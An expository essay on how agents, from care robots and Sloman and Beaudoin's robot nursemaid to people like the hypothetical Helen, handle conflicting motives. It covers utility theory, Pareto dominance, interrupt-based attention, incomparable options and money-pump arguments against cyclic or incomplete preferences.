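# Conflicting motives in designed agents, and why a best balance of long-term needs is hard to define

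## Motives, needs and what a best choice would require

A conflict of motives arises when an agent has several things to achieve or protect and no single action serves all of them. Animals, people and committees face such conflicts, as do machines designed to do more than one job. For example, a care robot on a hospital ward may have its battery at 12 per cent while a patient in the next room is trying to stand and may be about to fall, and a tray of medicines is due at the far end of the corridor. The robot can go to its charger, stay with the patient or deliver the medicines, but it can only do one of these at a time. Researchers in robotics, economics, philosophy and ethology (the study of animal behaviour) have asked how an agent should settle such a conflict, and whether "the best action" always has a definite meaning when motives conflict.

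A motive is a state in an agent that specifies something for it to do, achieve, keep or avoid, and that tends to influence what it does. Many motives are derivative, meaning that the agent has them only as a means to another. For example, the robot may have a motive to get through the corridor door, but that motive lapses as soon as a nurse takes the tray from it. Non-derivative motives are ones the agent has for their own sake. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, hold that people have several independent non-derivative motives, so no single top-level goal explains what they do. They also point out that a step towards a very important goal may matter little if other steps would lead there as well.

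The robot's motive to recharge is derivative if its engineers wrote a planner that works out that deliveries require charge, but not if they wired a low-battery signal directly to the behaviour of seeking the charger. A robot of the second design would keep recharging on its last day of service, even with no deliveries left to make.

A need is a condition that must hold for an agent or a community to survive or function, whether or not it has a motive to bring that condition about. The robot's joints need grease even if its software doesn't register this. The robot also has a motive to deliver medicines, though doing so meets none of its own needs. An agent must meet a short-term need within minutes or hours, such as having enough charge for the next round. The effects of neglecting a long-term need show only after months or years. Meeting a short-term need can conflict with meeting a long-term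 one. For example, fast charging before every round keeps the robot moving tonight but wears out its battery cells over the year. Urgency is a separate property of motives. Beaudoin and Sloman define a motive's terminal urgency as the time left before it is too late to satisfy the motive at all. They call urgency gradual when delay makes the result gradually worse. The possible fall has a terminal urgency of seconds, while the medicines become gradually more overdue.

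In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, Muraven (2017) argues for giving an agent several independent goals rather than one, because competing goals limit the damage a badly specified goal can do. He grants that such an agent is easily distracted and less efficient. It may also waste effort, since progress on one goal can widen the shortfall on another. A robot that turns back for the patient each time it nears the charger ends up neither helping the patient nor recharging. Muraven bases his argument on an analogy with human self-control and reports no test of it in a machine. Whether or not his argument holds, the difficulty of pursuing competing goals is real, and it is why an agent needs a decision procedure, a rule or mechanism that settles what to do.

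### What "optimal" presupposes

The most familiar decision procedure is to take the optimal action. Defining that action requires a fixed set of options to compare, a ranking of their possible outcomes, and a time horizon, which is the period over which the consequences count. It also requires probabilities for the outcomes, since the robot cannot be certain that the patient will fall.

Planning programs illustrate these requirements. *Evaluative Cognition*, a text on how agents plan, describes Markov decision planners, which build a tree of possible states of the world, linked by actions with known probabilities of leading from one state to the next. The programmer assumes a value for every state, and the planner searches for the policy that prescribes the best action in each one. For the care robot, someone would have to put a value on "patient on the floor, battery at 11 per cent, tray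 undelivered" before the search could begin.

Changing only the time horizon can change which choice is best. Over the next ten minutes, making the delivery may well be better than recharging, because 12 per cent charge is enough for one trip. Over the whole night, recharging first is better, because a robot that runs out of power in the corridor at two in the morning misses every later round.

### Four conditions and one utility function

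When outcomes are uncertain, the agent has to rank gambles as well as outcomes, and it can't do this by average payoff alone. Wahde (2007), in *Utility and rational decision-making*, compares an even chance of winning $3 or losing $2, which most people would take, with an even chance of winning $300,000 or losing $200,000. Most people would refuse the second gamble, even though its average gain is $50,000, because the average doesn't reflect how much each outcome matters to them.

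In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed when a single number can capture how much an outcome matters. They placed conditions on an agent's preferences, which textbooks usually give as four:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
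- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there are some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses the preference between them. If the robot ranks staying above delivering, it must still do so when there is a one-in-ten chance that a nurse will call it away whichever it chooses.

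When all four conditions hold, there is a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number (the average of the numbers, weighted by their probabilities). The function is unique up to multiplying by a positive constant and adding any constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) presents the conditions as both necessary and sufficient, so an agent that breaks one of them has no such function. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof of both existence and uniqueness. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent's preferences do, or should, meet the conditions, and not about the mathematics.

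To apply the theorem on the ward, a designer could set the utility scale by assigning 1 to a night on which everything goes well and 0 to a night on which the patient falls. She then considers a night on which nobody falls but the medicines arrive an hour late, and decides what chance of a fall she would accept to have them on time. If she would accept one in a thousand, the late delivery has a utility of 0.999. This is also the utility of staying with the patient if the robot's presence is sure to prevent a fall but makes the medicines an hour late. If leaving carries a 1-in-500 chance of a fall, its expected utility is 0.998, so the robot stays. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, the expected utility of leaving is 0.9995, so the robot goes.

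The theorem takes the designer's preferences as input, so she can't get her answers from it. Wahde also notes that critics have challenged every one of its conditions. Completeness is doubtful when outcomes differ so much in their implications that a person has no clear preference between them. Against continuity, he gives an example with three outcomes: winning $2, winning $1 and being killed. Continuity implies that, for good enough odds, a person would risk death for the extra dollar. That sounds absurd, though Wahde adds that people accept a small risk of death every day when they drive somewhere to save time. If a designer says that punctual medicines are not worth any chance of a fall, however small, her preferences violate continuity, and no utility function of this kind can represent them.

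### Dominance and the Pareto set

A designer who cannot answer such questions can still compare actions one motive at a time. The table shows four actions with invented scores out of ten for energy, safety and task. The last two columns give weighted totals. Weighting A is 0.2 for energy, 0.6 for safety and 0.2 for task, and weighting B is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the same order.

| Action | Energy | Safety | Task | Total, weighting A | Total, weighting B |
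|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger | 9 | 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Stay with the patient | 3 | 9 | 2 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| Make the delivery | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Wait in the corridor | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.1 |

One action dominates another if it is at least as good on every motive and better on at least one. Staying with the patient dominates waiting in the corridor because it scores the same on energy and higher on safety and task. The designer can therefore rule out waiting without deciding how much energy a gain in safety is worth. Each of the remaining three actions is best on some motive, so none dominates another. These three form the Pareto set, the actions that no available action dominates.

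Choosing a single best option requires weights, and the result depends on them. The best choice is the patient under weighting A and the charger under weighting B. If the weight on task stays at 0.1, the best choice changes when the weight on energy passes about 0.49, and the designer can't determine from the scores whether the energy weight should be above or below that figure.

An undominated action can also lose under a weighted sum whatever the weights are. Suppose the robot could walk the patient slowly towards the charger while carrying the tray, and that this would score 4 on each motive. No action in the table dominates this compromise. Its total is 4 under any weights that add up to 1, but at least one of the three specialised actions always totals more than 4. A designer who thinks the compromise is the sensible choice will need a different decision procedure to select it.

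A real robot has produced much the same pattern. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, score six actions of an eldercare robot on seven duties, among them honouring commitments, staying ready for work and doing the patient good. In their example, charging dominates three of the actions: engaging the patient, warning the patient and notifying someone else. Charging, giving a reminder and seeking a task remain, and the robot gives the reminder. It sorts the actions using a principle that compares two at a time, as the same team describe in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*. The principle comes from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, expect ethicists to agree often, because people agree more readily on how machines should treat them than on how they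 should treat one another. That is plausible, but the robot has no cases to learn from where ethicists disagree.

### The case for a single scale

Those who favour a single scale argue that whatever the robot does implies some weighting of its motives. If it stays with the patient while the medicines wait, it has in effect treated staying as more important than delivering them on time. A designer who doesn't write down weights still leaves them implicit in the order of her program's instructions, whereas written weights can be inspected, debated and corrected. A single scale also keeps choices consistent with one another. An agent whose choices are inconsistent may fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together leave it poorer.

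Engineers often work this way already. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a self-driving car planner that adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, then takes the trajectory with the best total. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios, and according to Wang nobody claims the weights are a defensible ethical judgement. A defender of the single scale can answer that this is a reason to examine the weights. In Wang's other example, the allocation of donated livers, one candidate rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. Anyone can read and contest this trade-off. Bertsimas and colleagues, whose study Wang discusses, simulated hundreds of such rules, identified the dominated ones and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

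A single scale also does not require an agent that reasons. Wahde describes *Stentor*, a single-celled animal that feeds while attached to a rock and has four ways of escaping a noxious substance, from turning away to letting go. In a simple model, feeding has a constant utility, the utilities of the four escapes rise and decay with exposure, and the animal does whatever currently has the highest utility. With suitable constants, the model reproduces the animal's behaviour quite accurately, including changes in the order of the escapes. Because the modeller picks the constants to fit, this shows that one scale is sufficient for such behaviour, but not that anything in the cell works that way.

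The claim that every choice reveals a utility has a similar weakness. *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* points out that an agent may choose by a mechanism that never reduces its motives to one number. If the choice defines the utility, the utility cannot also explain the choice. Wang adds that economists who infer preferences from choices assume completeness from the outset. These objections weaken the idea that the robot must already have a utility function, but they are less of a problem for the advice that its designer should write one. The obstacle there is more practical. Wahde reports that assigning utilities by hand becomes unmanageable beyond a few behaviours, because the designer has to judge how useful each one is in every relevant situation. He and his co-workers evolve the functions by computer instead, though someone must still decide what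 counts as success.

Each presupposition of a best choice can also fail on its own. The ranking may have gaps. Beaudoin and Sloman believe, for example, that a goal that serves one's health can't be ranked against a goal that serves one's friendships. The options may be endless, so that an agent has to satisfice, which means accepting the first option that meets a set standard. When benefits arrive at different times, the best choice can depend on the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a benefit for each step of delay. A motive may act as a constraint that no gain elsewhere can offset, in which case no weight can represent it. And where the needs belong to many people, Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining their rankings into one meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

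## A robot nursemaid with more problems than it can attend to

Even an agent that can rank all its goals needs time to do so, and the situation may change before it has finished. Its designer therefore has to decide which goals it considers and when it should interrupt one to deal with another. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, addressed this problem in reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that human activity almost always serves several motives at once, while the programs meant to simulate it did not.

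Simon treated the human mind as a serial processor, one that can do only a few things at a time. Such a processor can still serve many needs by putting its goals in a queue and finishing one before starting the next. According to Simon, this works if the goals together take up only a small fraction of the available time and each arises well before it becomes critical. An animal has to get hungry early enough to find food before its reserves run out, so the right moment depends on how much it can store and how long a search is likely to take. The agent also needs rules for ending work on a goal, or the first goal in the queue could occupy it forever. Simon listed four: the agent stops when it has achieved the goal, has a good enough result, has spent a set amount of time, or has failed with every method it has tried.

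He also pointed out that one goal can contain several criteria. A gentleman at dinner wants to satisfy his hunger, but with food he has bought legally and in a manner his culture accepts. His choice of meal has to meet every criterion, and he doesn't need to combine them into a score. This works well as long as some option meets them all, but when none does, the agent can't tell from the list which criterion to give up.

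A queue doesn't let an animal stop eating when it hears a predator, so Simon added an interrupt system, which monitors for urgent needs while other work goes on and can suspend that work. Sudden events, alarming memories and bodily needs that have passed a threshold can all trigger it. He identified much of what people call emotion with the working of this system. In his account, interruptions are mostly useful, but a strong, persistent stimulus can keep interrupting the agent's response to it, so that the agent never deals with it.

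Sloman and Croucher (1981) applied similar reasoning to machines in *Why robots will have emotions*. They argued that emotions involve one motive disturbing processes that other motives started, for example when an agent sees or imagines that something it wanted to prevent has happened. Sloman developed the argument in *Motives, Mechanisms and Emotions* (1987). He later wrote that the key idea of both papers, which he traced back to Simon, was that an agent with limited resources and many changing motives in a largely unpredictable world needs mechanisms that also happen to be capable of producing emotional states. To feel those emotions, the agent would need further mechanisms for monitoring itself.

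Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) classify the accounts of Simon and of Sloman and Croucher as "conflict" theories of emotion, and offer another of their own, in which emotions mark important turning points in an agent's plans. Beaudoin and Sloman object that people constantly revise their plans, even for very important goals, without any emotion. Whether or not interrupts explain emotion, any agent with more goals than it can consider at once needs a way to decide which ones to consider.

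Sloman's 1987 paper also named some of the parts such an agent would need. A motive generator creates a new motive when certain conditions arise, and a motive comparator chooses between motives. AI programs of the period tended to have a single top-level goal and so needed little of this. The Cogsweb Project's *`Noncognitive' States and Processes* lists what a designer has to work out for an agent with several motives: which processes produce new ones, how to represent them, which processes select among them, and how one motive, such as a fear, should affect the pursuit of another.

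### The nursery

In 1986, Sloman sketched an imaginary nursery for robots as a test case for these questions, and he and Beaudoin turned it into a detailed specification in 1991. Robot babies wander through play areas with ditches around the outside. Falling into a ditch can kill a baby, as can a flat battery, an illness or too many injuries. Babies get injured when overcrowding makes some of them start hitting others, and a baby with this habit has to spend time alone to lose it.

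Simple robot nannies move among the babies. They can't communicate with each other, see through walls or leave their section of the nursery without an order, and most can carry only one baby. A single immobile robot nursemaid outside the nursery receives their signals and sends them instructions. Its job is to keep as many babies as possible safe and well, but it can't process every signal it gets.

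The nursemaid has a separate non-derivative motive to look after each baby, so each new baby adds a motive. Its remedies also interfere with one another. An injured baby with a low battery needs both the infirmary and the recharge point, but it can't be at both at once. Taking a baby to the recharge point adds to the crowd there. The infirmary works more slowly once it holds more than three babies, and it works only while a nanny is present, which leaves one fewer nanny to watch the ditches.

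Simon's queue would break down quickly in such a nursery. Suppose each baby needs five minutes of attention per hour. Twelve babies would take up the whole hour, and with a thirteenth the queue would grow without limit, no matter how sensibly the nursemaid ordered it.

### From a low battery to an instruction

When a baby's battery runs low, a nearby nanny detects this and sends a signal with three parts: an intensity, the sender's identity and a description of the problem. The nanny sets the intensity by a simple rule. It rises as a battery loses charge or as a baby gets closer to a ditch, and it is always high for a dead robot, which makes the other babies more likely to fall ill. No nanny can detect a baby that has wandered into an unsupervised section, so the nursemaid has to infer such problems and signal them to itself.

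The intensity of the signal determines the resulting goal's insistence, which is its tendency to get the nursemaid's attention. Insistence has to be a quick, rough estimate of how important and urgent the goal is, because a careful estimate would use up the attention the nursemaid is trying to save. An attention filter then blocks any goal whose insistence is below a threshold, which is higher while the nursemaid is working on something urgent and important.

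If the filter's threshold is too high, the nursemaid may finish a plan for the infirmary while a baby rolls into a ditch. If it is too low, new signals may interrupt every plan before it is complete. Beaudoin and Sloman accept such mistakes in exchange for speed. They describe what the threshold should depend on but give no formula for it.

If the signal gets through, the nursemaid assesses the goal more carefully, considering its importance, its urgency, the effort it requires, and whether there is an opportunity, meaning a situation that makes the goal easier to achieve than usual. For example, if the nursemaid is already heading for the recharge point with nothing to carry, recharging the baby may temporarily take precedence over a more important goal.

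Urgency takes several forms. The baby's low battery has terminal urgency, because after a certain time it will be flat. Other goals become more and less urgent in cycles, as sowing seeds does with the seasons. When a baby is near a ditch, delay makes harm more likely but not more severe. Beaudoin and Sloman compare this to leaving a bicycle unlocked for longer, which increases the chance of theft but not the owner's loss.

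Assessing and planning also take time, so the nursemaid has to decide which goal to think about next and how thoroughly. If a goal is obviously urgent and important, estimating how long the planning will take only delays it. The planner must also be able to stop early, so Beaudoin and Sloman want it to work like what Dean and Boddy called an anytime algorithm, which can give an answer whenever it stops and a better one the longer it runs. In a hurry, the nursemaid can get a nanny moving and finish the plan later, or leave the details to the nanny. Leaving them to the nanny is risky, because nannies don't know which areas are crowded and may carry a baby through a dangerous one.

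A more insistent goal may still interrupt the plan. The nursemaid then stores the unfinished plan and has to check that it still makes sense before resuming it. If the baby has already reached the charger, the nursemaid should drop the original goal altogether.

Some researchers in the late 1980s doubted that an agent in a fast-changing world needs so much deliberation. Agre and Chapman's program Pengi played an arcade game without planning. It proposed actions in response to its immediate surroundings and chose among them. Sanborn and Hendler's program CROS crossed a simulated four-lane road using only the actions left, right and stop. Beaudoin and Sloman agree that the nursemaid should have reflexes for emergencies. But Pengi considered only what was close to it and CROS had one lasting goal, while the nursemaid hears about problems all over the nursery and can't respond to all of them.

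### Three alarms

Beaudoin and Sloman illustrate the design with three signals that arrive close together.

| Time | Problem | Sender | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Area 2 holds four babies, one above the safe limit | Nursemaid | 3 |
| 14 | A baby in area 1 has a low battery | Nanny | 4 |
| 16 | An older baby is missing | Nursemaid | 5 |

The nursemaid deals with the overcrowding first, by ordering a nanny to move a baby from area 2 to area 1. It has begun to consider the low battery when it infers that the older baby is nowhere in view, and this signal is intense enough to interrupt. The nursemaid asks every nanny to report what it can see, sets a reminder to send one nanny to search if the baby doesn't turn up, and returns to the battery. It orders a nanny to take the baby with the low battery to the recharge point in area 4, and another nanny to move a baby out of area 4 to make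 room. The missing baby still hasn't turned up, so the nursemaid sends a nanny to the only section it hasn't checked. Meanwhile, it pays no attention to another baby whose battery is running low.

This result depends on the two-unit gaps between the signals. Suppose all three had arrived at time 16, and take the following invented times to handle. Planning for the overcrowding takes two time units. Planning the recharge also takes two, and the instruction must go out within four units or the baby's battery will run out on the way. Asking the nannies for reports takes one unit, and planning a full search takes another two.

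If the nursemaid finishes with the most intense signal before turning to the next, it spends three units on the missing baby and sends the recharge instruction after five, which is too late. The instruction is also too late if the nursemaid follows the order in the original scenario, spending two units on overcrowding, one on reports and two on the recharge. The nursemaid succeeds if it asks for reports, plans the recharge and leaves everything else until later, because it then sends the recharge instruction after three units. A filter that blocked signals below 4 would exclude the overcrowding, but the nursemaid would still have to notice the deadline and split the search into two parts. Insistence can therefore get a goal considered, but it does not reliably show when to handle that goal relative to the others.

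With three goals, the nursemaid could compare every order in which to pursue them. Ten goals have more than three million possible orders, and the babies keep moving while it compares them. A best order may exist, but the nursemaid could lose more babies by searching for it than by acting on a passable one.

### Goals without a common scale

More computing power would ease that difficulty, but Beaudoin and Sloman also doubt that a complete ranking always exists. They argue that an agent can act on facts without turning them into numbers, whereas many psychologists had assumed that motives vary along numerical scales, so that an agent can compare any two of them. They describe an administrator who refuses to tolerate discrimination on irrelevant grounds and so opposes a committee proposal that involves it. They grant that someone could represent this norm as an infinite or nearly infinite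 weight, but the administrator needs no number to apply it. Similarly, the nursemaid could judge how urgent a recharge is by listing what will go wrong if it waits.

These examples show only that an agent can choose without using numbers. An observer might still find numbers that fit all its choices. Beaudoin and Sloman further argue that goals of health and friendship can't be ranked against each other, because the two kinds of goal serve independent higher-level motivators. Even if the agent scored the goals under each motivator, the two sets of scores would have no common unit. The agent would then have only a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of goals unranked. Whether others could exploit such an agent through a series of trades depends on how it chooses between unranked goals.

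They add that a common scale would make the ordering of a person's goals transitive, which they say is contrary to the facts. This argument is weaker, because people who choose inconsistently may have a scale and misapply it. In mathematics, a partial ordering is also transitive, so a person who really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has neither a complete ranking nor a partial one.

The nursery gives mixed support to the idea of goals without a common scale. An observer can score the nursemaid on a single scale by counting the babies that survive. But the nursemaid should also, other things being equal, prefer older, faster and healthier babies, and the specification doesn't define how to weigh these qualities against each other. Suppose the infirmary has room for one more baby, and the nursemaid must choose between an old, slow one and a young, fast one with the same injuries. It can't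 rank them unless its designer adds weights for age and speed. It will still act, perhaps by admitting whichever baby a nanny can reach first.

### Motives that bring the agent no reward

Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, argued that an agent can adopt a motive and act on it without expecting any reward. The agent's architecture, the way its mechanisms fit together, can generate motives directly, so that certain situations trigger a motive much as a puff of air triggers a blink. In the nursery, a signal about a ditch produces the goal of moving the baby, and the nursemaid doesn't have to receive or predict a reward for the rescue. The care robot with a hard-wired motive to recharge is a simpler case.

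The natural reply is that the designer or evolution has already done the optimising. The designer gave the nursemaid this motive because rescues save babies, and evolution favoured animals whose motives helped them leave descendants. Sloman accepts that evolution may favour a motive generator for its benefits. Exploration, for example, may give a young animal knowledge that becomes useful only much later. But these benefits explain why the mechanism exists, and the animal doesn't need to know about them or aim at them. A critic could insist that satisfying the motive is itself the reward, but this would make the claim true by definition, and it would no longer describe how the agent works.

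Sloman's answer is a convincing account of the agent, but it is less help to a designer choosing which nursemaid to build. She could try many versions with different filters and keep the one that loses the fewest babies. She would then be optimising, even though the nursemaid is not, and would face the same difficulty in defining the best outcome. She would have to decide whether one death is worse than three serious injuries, and how long to run each version before counting. Appealing to evolution wouldn't settle this, because natural selection favours whatever left more descendants than its rivals under past conditions, which may be neither the best possible design nor suited to present conditions.

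### What the researchers built

Beaudoin was still writing the program when the 1991 proposal appeared. His doctoral thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents* (1994), gives a much fuller design for the nursemaid, called NML1, but he implemented only part of it. He based the design on Michael Georgeff's Procedural Reasoning System, which selects ready-made procedures as events occur and can switch between them.

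Ian Wright, who worked with Sloman at Birmingham, later built MINDER1, a simplified agent of the same type that looks after robots in a simulated nursery. He and Sloman reported that it could enter a state they called perturbance, in which insistent motives keep pulling attention away from what the agent is trying to do. Their result supports Sloman's claim that such an architecture can produce a state characteristic of many emotions, but it is not evidence that an agent built this way would be a good nursemaid.

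Beaudoin and Sloman hoped that performance in the nursery would become a rigorous test for theories of motive processing. Such a test would put different nursemaids in charge of identical groups of babies and count deaths and injuries as the number of babies rises. One nursemaid might have a variable filter, another might have a fixed threshold, and a third might visit each problem in turn. There seem to be no published results of this kind for the nursery, although researchers have compared ways of choosing actions in other simulated worlds. No one seems to have tested whether a nursemaid that leaves some goals unranked keeps more babies alive than one that scores every goal on a single scale.

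## Two goods that cannot be ranked

Helen has asthma, and her doctor expects the air in her city to damage her lungs over the next twenty years. She could move to a town on the coast, where the air is clean, but her closest friend lives in the city and the friendship would probably fade if she left. After months of thought, Helen prefers neither option. Beaudoin and Sloman's partial ordering allows the two options to be unranked, but a defender of complete rankings can reply that Helen is indifferent between them, so they are tied.

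Philosophers use the small-improvement test to check for a tie. Suppose Helen's landlord offers to cut her rent by £20 a month if she stays, and call staying at the lower rent A-plus. Helen prefers A-plus to A. If A and B were tied, she would also prefer A-plus to B, because any advantage breaks a tie. But saving £20 a month doesn't help Helen choose between her lungs and her friend. She still has no preference, so A and B were never tied. Wang applies the test to a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and looking after his mother. The student would still be undecided even if he could contribute slightly more to the war.

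In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap. He cites an example from the economist Robert Aumann, in which someone prefers cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea when coffee is likely, but prefers the gamble when coffee is unlikely. In between, there may be a range of odds at which she has no preference, and no exact point at which cocoa and the gamble are tied.

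No single utility function can represent Helen's preferences. It would have to give A and A-plus the same number as B, and therefore the same number as each other, although she prefers A-plus to A. *Why Not Subagents?* derives the same contradiction from a person's preferences among pizza toppings. Several functions together can represent her preferences, however. Suppose one function, which gives more weight to health, assigns 10 to B, 6 to A-plus and 5 to A, while another, which gives more weight to friendship, assigns 9 to A-plus, 8 to A and 4 to B. If Helen prefers one option to another exactly when both functions give it the higher number, she prefers A-plus to A and ranks neither against B. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) proves that a family of utility functions, possibly infinite, can represent incomplete preferences that meet certain other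 conditions. It also quotes Aumann's view that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

A designer could remove the gap with a more permissive rule, under which one option is at least as good as another if any of the functions scores it at least as high. Helen would then treat B as tied with both A and A-plus, while still preferring A-plus to A. Her preferences would be complete but no longer transitive. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) studies both kinds of rule, and mixtures of them, for agents who are unsure of the probabilities. Some mixtures violate both completeness and transitivity.

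Unranked options are also different from undominated ones. Wang compares three apples and four oranges with one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, since each has more of one fruit, yet one shopper may be indifferent between them while another has no preference at all. Someone may even clearly prefer one of two undominated options, as in Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. A designer who has found the Pareto set therefore still doesn't know which of its members are hard to rank.

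### What the missing preference could mean

Helen may simply lack information. If she doesn't know how badly the city air will affect her, a £20 rent cut won't settle the matter, so the small-improvement test can't distinguish ignorance from a real gap in the ranking. A lung test might show which it is. Wang argues that Sartre's student would still find his choice hard even if he could predict exactly what would happen to the war effort and his mother, and reports that most philosophers in the field agree. A minority hold that the difficulty is always a lack of knowledge. They can answer that the student could know every consequence and still not know how much each one is worth.

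The philosopher Joseph Raz held that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. On this view, Helen could know everything relevant about her lungs and her friend and still find neither choice better. Raz took the mark of such cases to be that one option can be slightly improved without becoming better than the other.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like these can be compared. She says they are "on a par", which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If Helen and her friend barely spoke to each other, Helen would clearly prefer the coast, so she can compare a poor friendship with good health. If that friendship then improved in tiny steps until it was as close as it really is, Chang thinks it implausible that any one step could make the options incomparable. Her critics can reply that many tiny steps add up to a large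 change, as grains of sand add up to a heap. Chang and Wang agree that people can often form a preference by deliberating, without learning any new facts.

In *Hard Choices* (1986), Isaac Levi considers agents who must act before they have resolved a conflict among their values. He allows an agent to choose any option that comes first in at least one of the rankings she still takes seriously. With A, A-plus and B all available, Helen could choose A-plus or B but not A. In Levi's view, Helen lacks a preference because she has not finished her inquiry, and she may settle the question later.

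It may also be indeterminate whether Helen has a preference. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) uses a choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist to distinguish this indeterminacy from incompleteness, and argues that the difference affects whether others can exploit the person.

These distinctions affect what an agent should do. A machine that lacks information should look for more before it acts, but more information won't help if the options are incomparable. Developers often collect data in a way that hides the difference. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the people whose judgements developers use to align AI systems generally have to pick one of two alternatives and cannot answer that the two are incomparable. If Helen had to pick repeatedly, she might choose A and B equally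 often. A program that fitted a utility function to her answers would conclude that A and B were tied, and would wrongly predict that a £20 rent cut would keep her in the city.

### When the motives vote

Helen might try to avoid weighing health against friendship by choosing whichever option better satisfies most of her motives. Gustafsson cites Kenneth May, who in 1954 described a person who prefers whichever option is better on at least two of three criteria. Suppose Helen can also move to a village that is cheap and has fairly clean air but no train to the city. The coast is expensive and has a direct train.

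| Motive | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Coast | Village | City |
| Friendship | City | Coast | Village |
| Money | Village | City | Coast |

Health and friendship favour the coast over the village, health and money favour the village over the city, and friendship and money favour the city over the coast. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so voting gives Helen no best option. Each motive ranks the options consistently, and the cycle appears only when Helen counts votes. The same cycle can arise when people vote, and Arrow's theorem generalises the problem. Helen could escape the cycle by adding up how strongly each motive favours each option, but that requires the common scale that voting was supposed to avoid.

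Cycles can also arise without a vote. Gustafsson describes someone with a sweet tooth who can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar in her coffee. When two cups taste the same, she prefers the one with less sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three.

### Paying to return to the start

A money-pump argument aims to show that such preferences are irrational, because they can lead a person to pay for something she could have kept for nothing. Suppose Helen adopts the result of the vote as her preference. She has a flat in the city, and a broker who knows her preferences offers her three swaps:

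1. She gives up the city for the village, which she prefers.
2. She gives up the village for the coast, which she prefers.
3. She gives up the coast and pays £100 to return to the city. The fee is small enough that she still prefers the city.

Helen is back where she started with £100 less, and the broker can begin again.

She can avoid this if she knows about all the offers in advance. She would see that, once on the coast, she would pay to go back to the city. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her in the city £100 poorer, which she likes less than the village, so she would take the village and refuse the second swap.

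Gustafsson avoids this by changing the order of the offers. The broker first offers to leave Helen alone for £100. If she refuses, he offers her the coast, and if she refuses that, he offers her the village. The offers stop once she accepts one. Helen reasons backwards from the last offer, where she would take the village over the city. When the broker offers the coast, she is therefore choosing between the coast and the village, and would take the coast. So at the start she is choosing between the city with £100 less and the coast, and she prefers the city. She pays, although she could have kept her flat for nothing by refusing every offer.

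The loss can be large or small. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) concerns a measure of how much money a trader could extract from inconsistent purchases. In its example, a consumer pays 11 for one basket of goods when a second would have cost 8. After prices change, she pays 9 for the second basket when the first would have cost 7. A trader who bought each basket at its lower price and sold it to her at the price she paid would make 5 on sales of 20.

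Gustafsson grants that in practice people don't let others keep pumping them for money. He argues that this doesn't vindicate cyclic preferences, because a person who has to change her preferences to stop losing money had a good reason to change them.

### Exploiting a gap

Suppose Helen has no preference between health and friendship, as in her original choice, and now holds A-plus, the city flat at the lower rent. The broker offers her B in exchange, and since she doesn't prefer A-plus to B, she doesn't object. He then offers her A for B, and she doesn't object to that either. She ends up in the same flat at the higher rent, worse off than when she started.

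Unlike the cycle, this sequence doesn't force Helen to accept either swap, and if she accepts only the first, the broker has merely moved her to the coast. Gustafsson therefore considers the sequence a poor scheme for an exploiter. He also argues that a careful Helen would refuse the first swap, because it can't lead to anything she prefers to A-plus and might lead to something worse. He then constructs a sequence that exploits this caution.

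Suppose Helen has her city flat and ranks it neither above nor below the coast, even if one of them comes with a small fee. She knows that the broker will make four offers in turn, and that accepting any of them ends the process:

1. Keep the flat and pay £10.
2. Keep the flat and pay £20.
3. Move to the coast for nothing.
4. Move to the coast and pay £10.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the flat and pays nothing. At the last offer, she might choose either the flat or the coast with a £10 fee. Refusing the earlier free move to the coast therefore risks getting the coast with a fee and can't lead to anything she prefers to the free move, so she would accept it. This means that when the broker asks for £20, she is choosing between paying it and moving to the coast, and might do either. Refusing to pay £10 at the start therefore risks paying £20 and can't lead to anything she prefers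 to paying £10, so this time her caution forces her to pay the £10.

### Refusing what is worse than a past refusal

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. He thinks a crucial assumption in the argument for completeness is probably false. An agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself from money pumps by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

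After giving up A-plus for B, Helen would refuse A and stay on the coast. The rule also protects her in the longer sequence. If she has refused the free move to the coast, she wouldn't pay £10 for it, and if she has refused to pay £10 for the flat, she wouldn't pay £20. She can therefore refuse every offer without risk and keep her flat.

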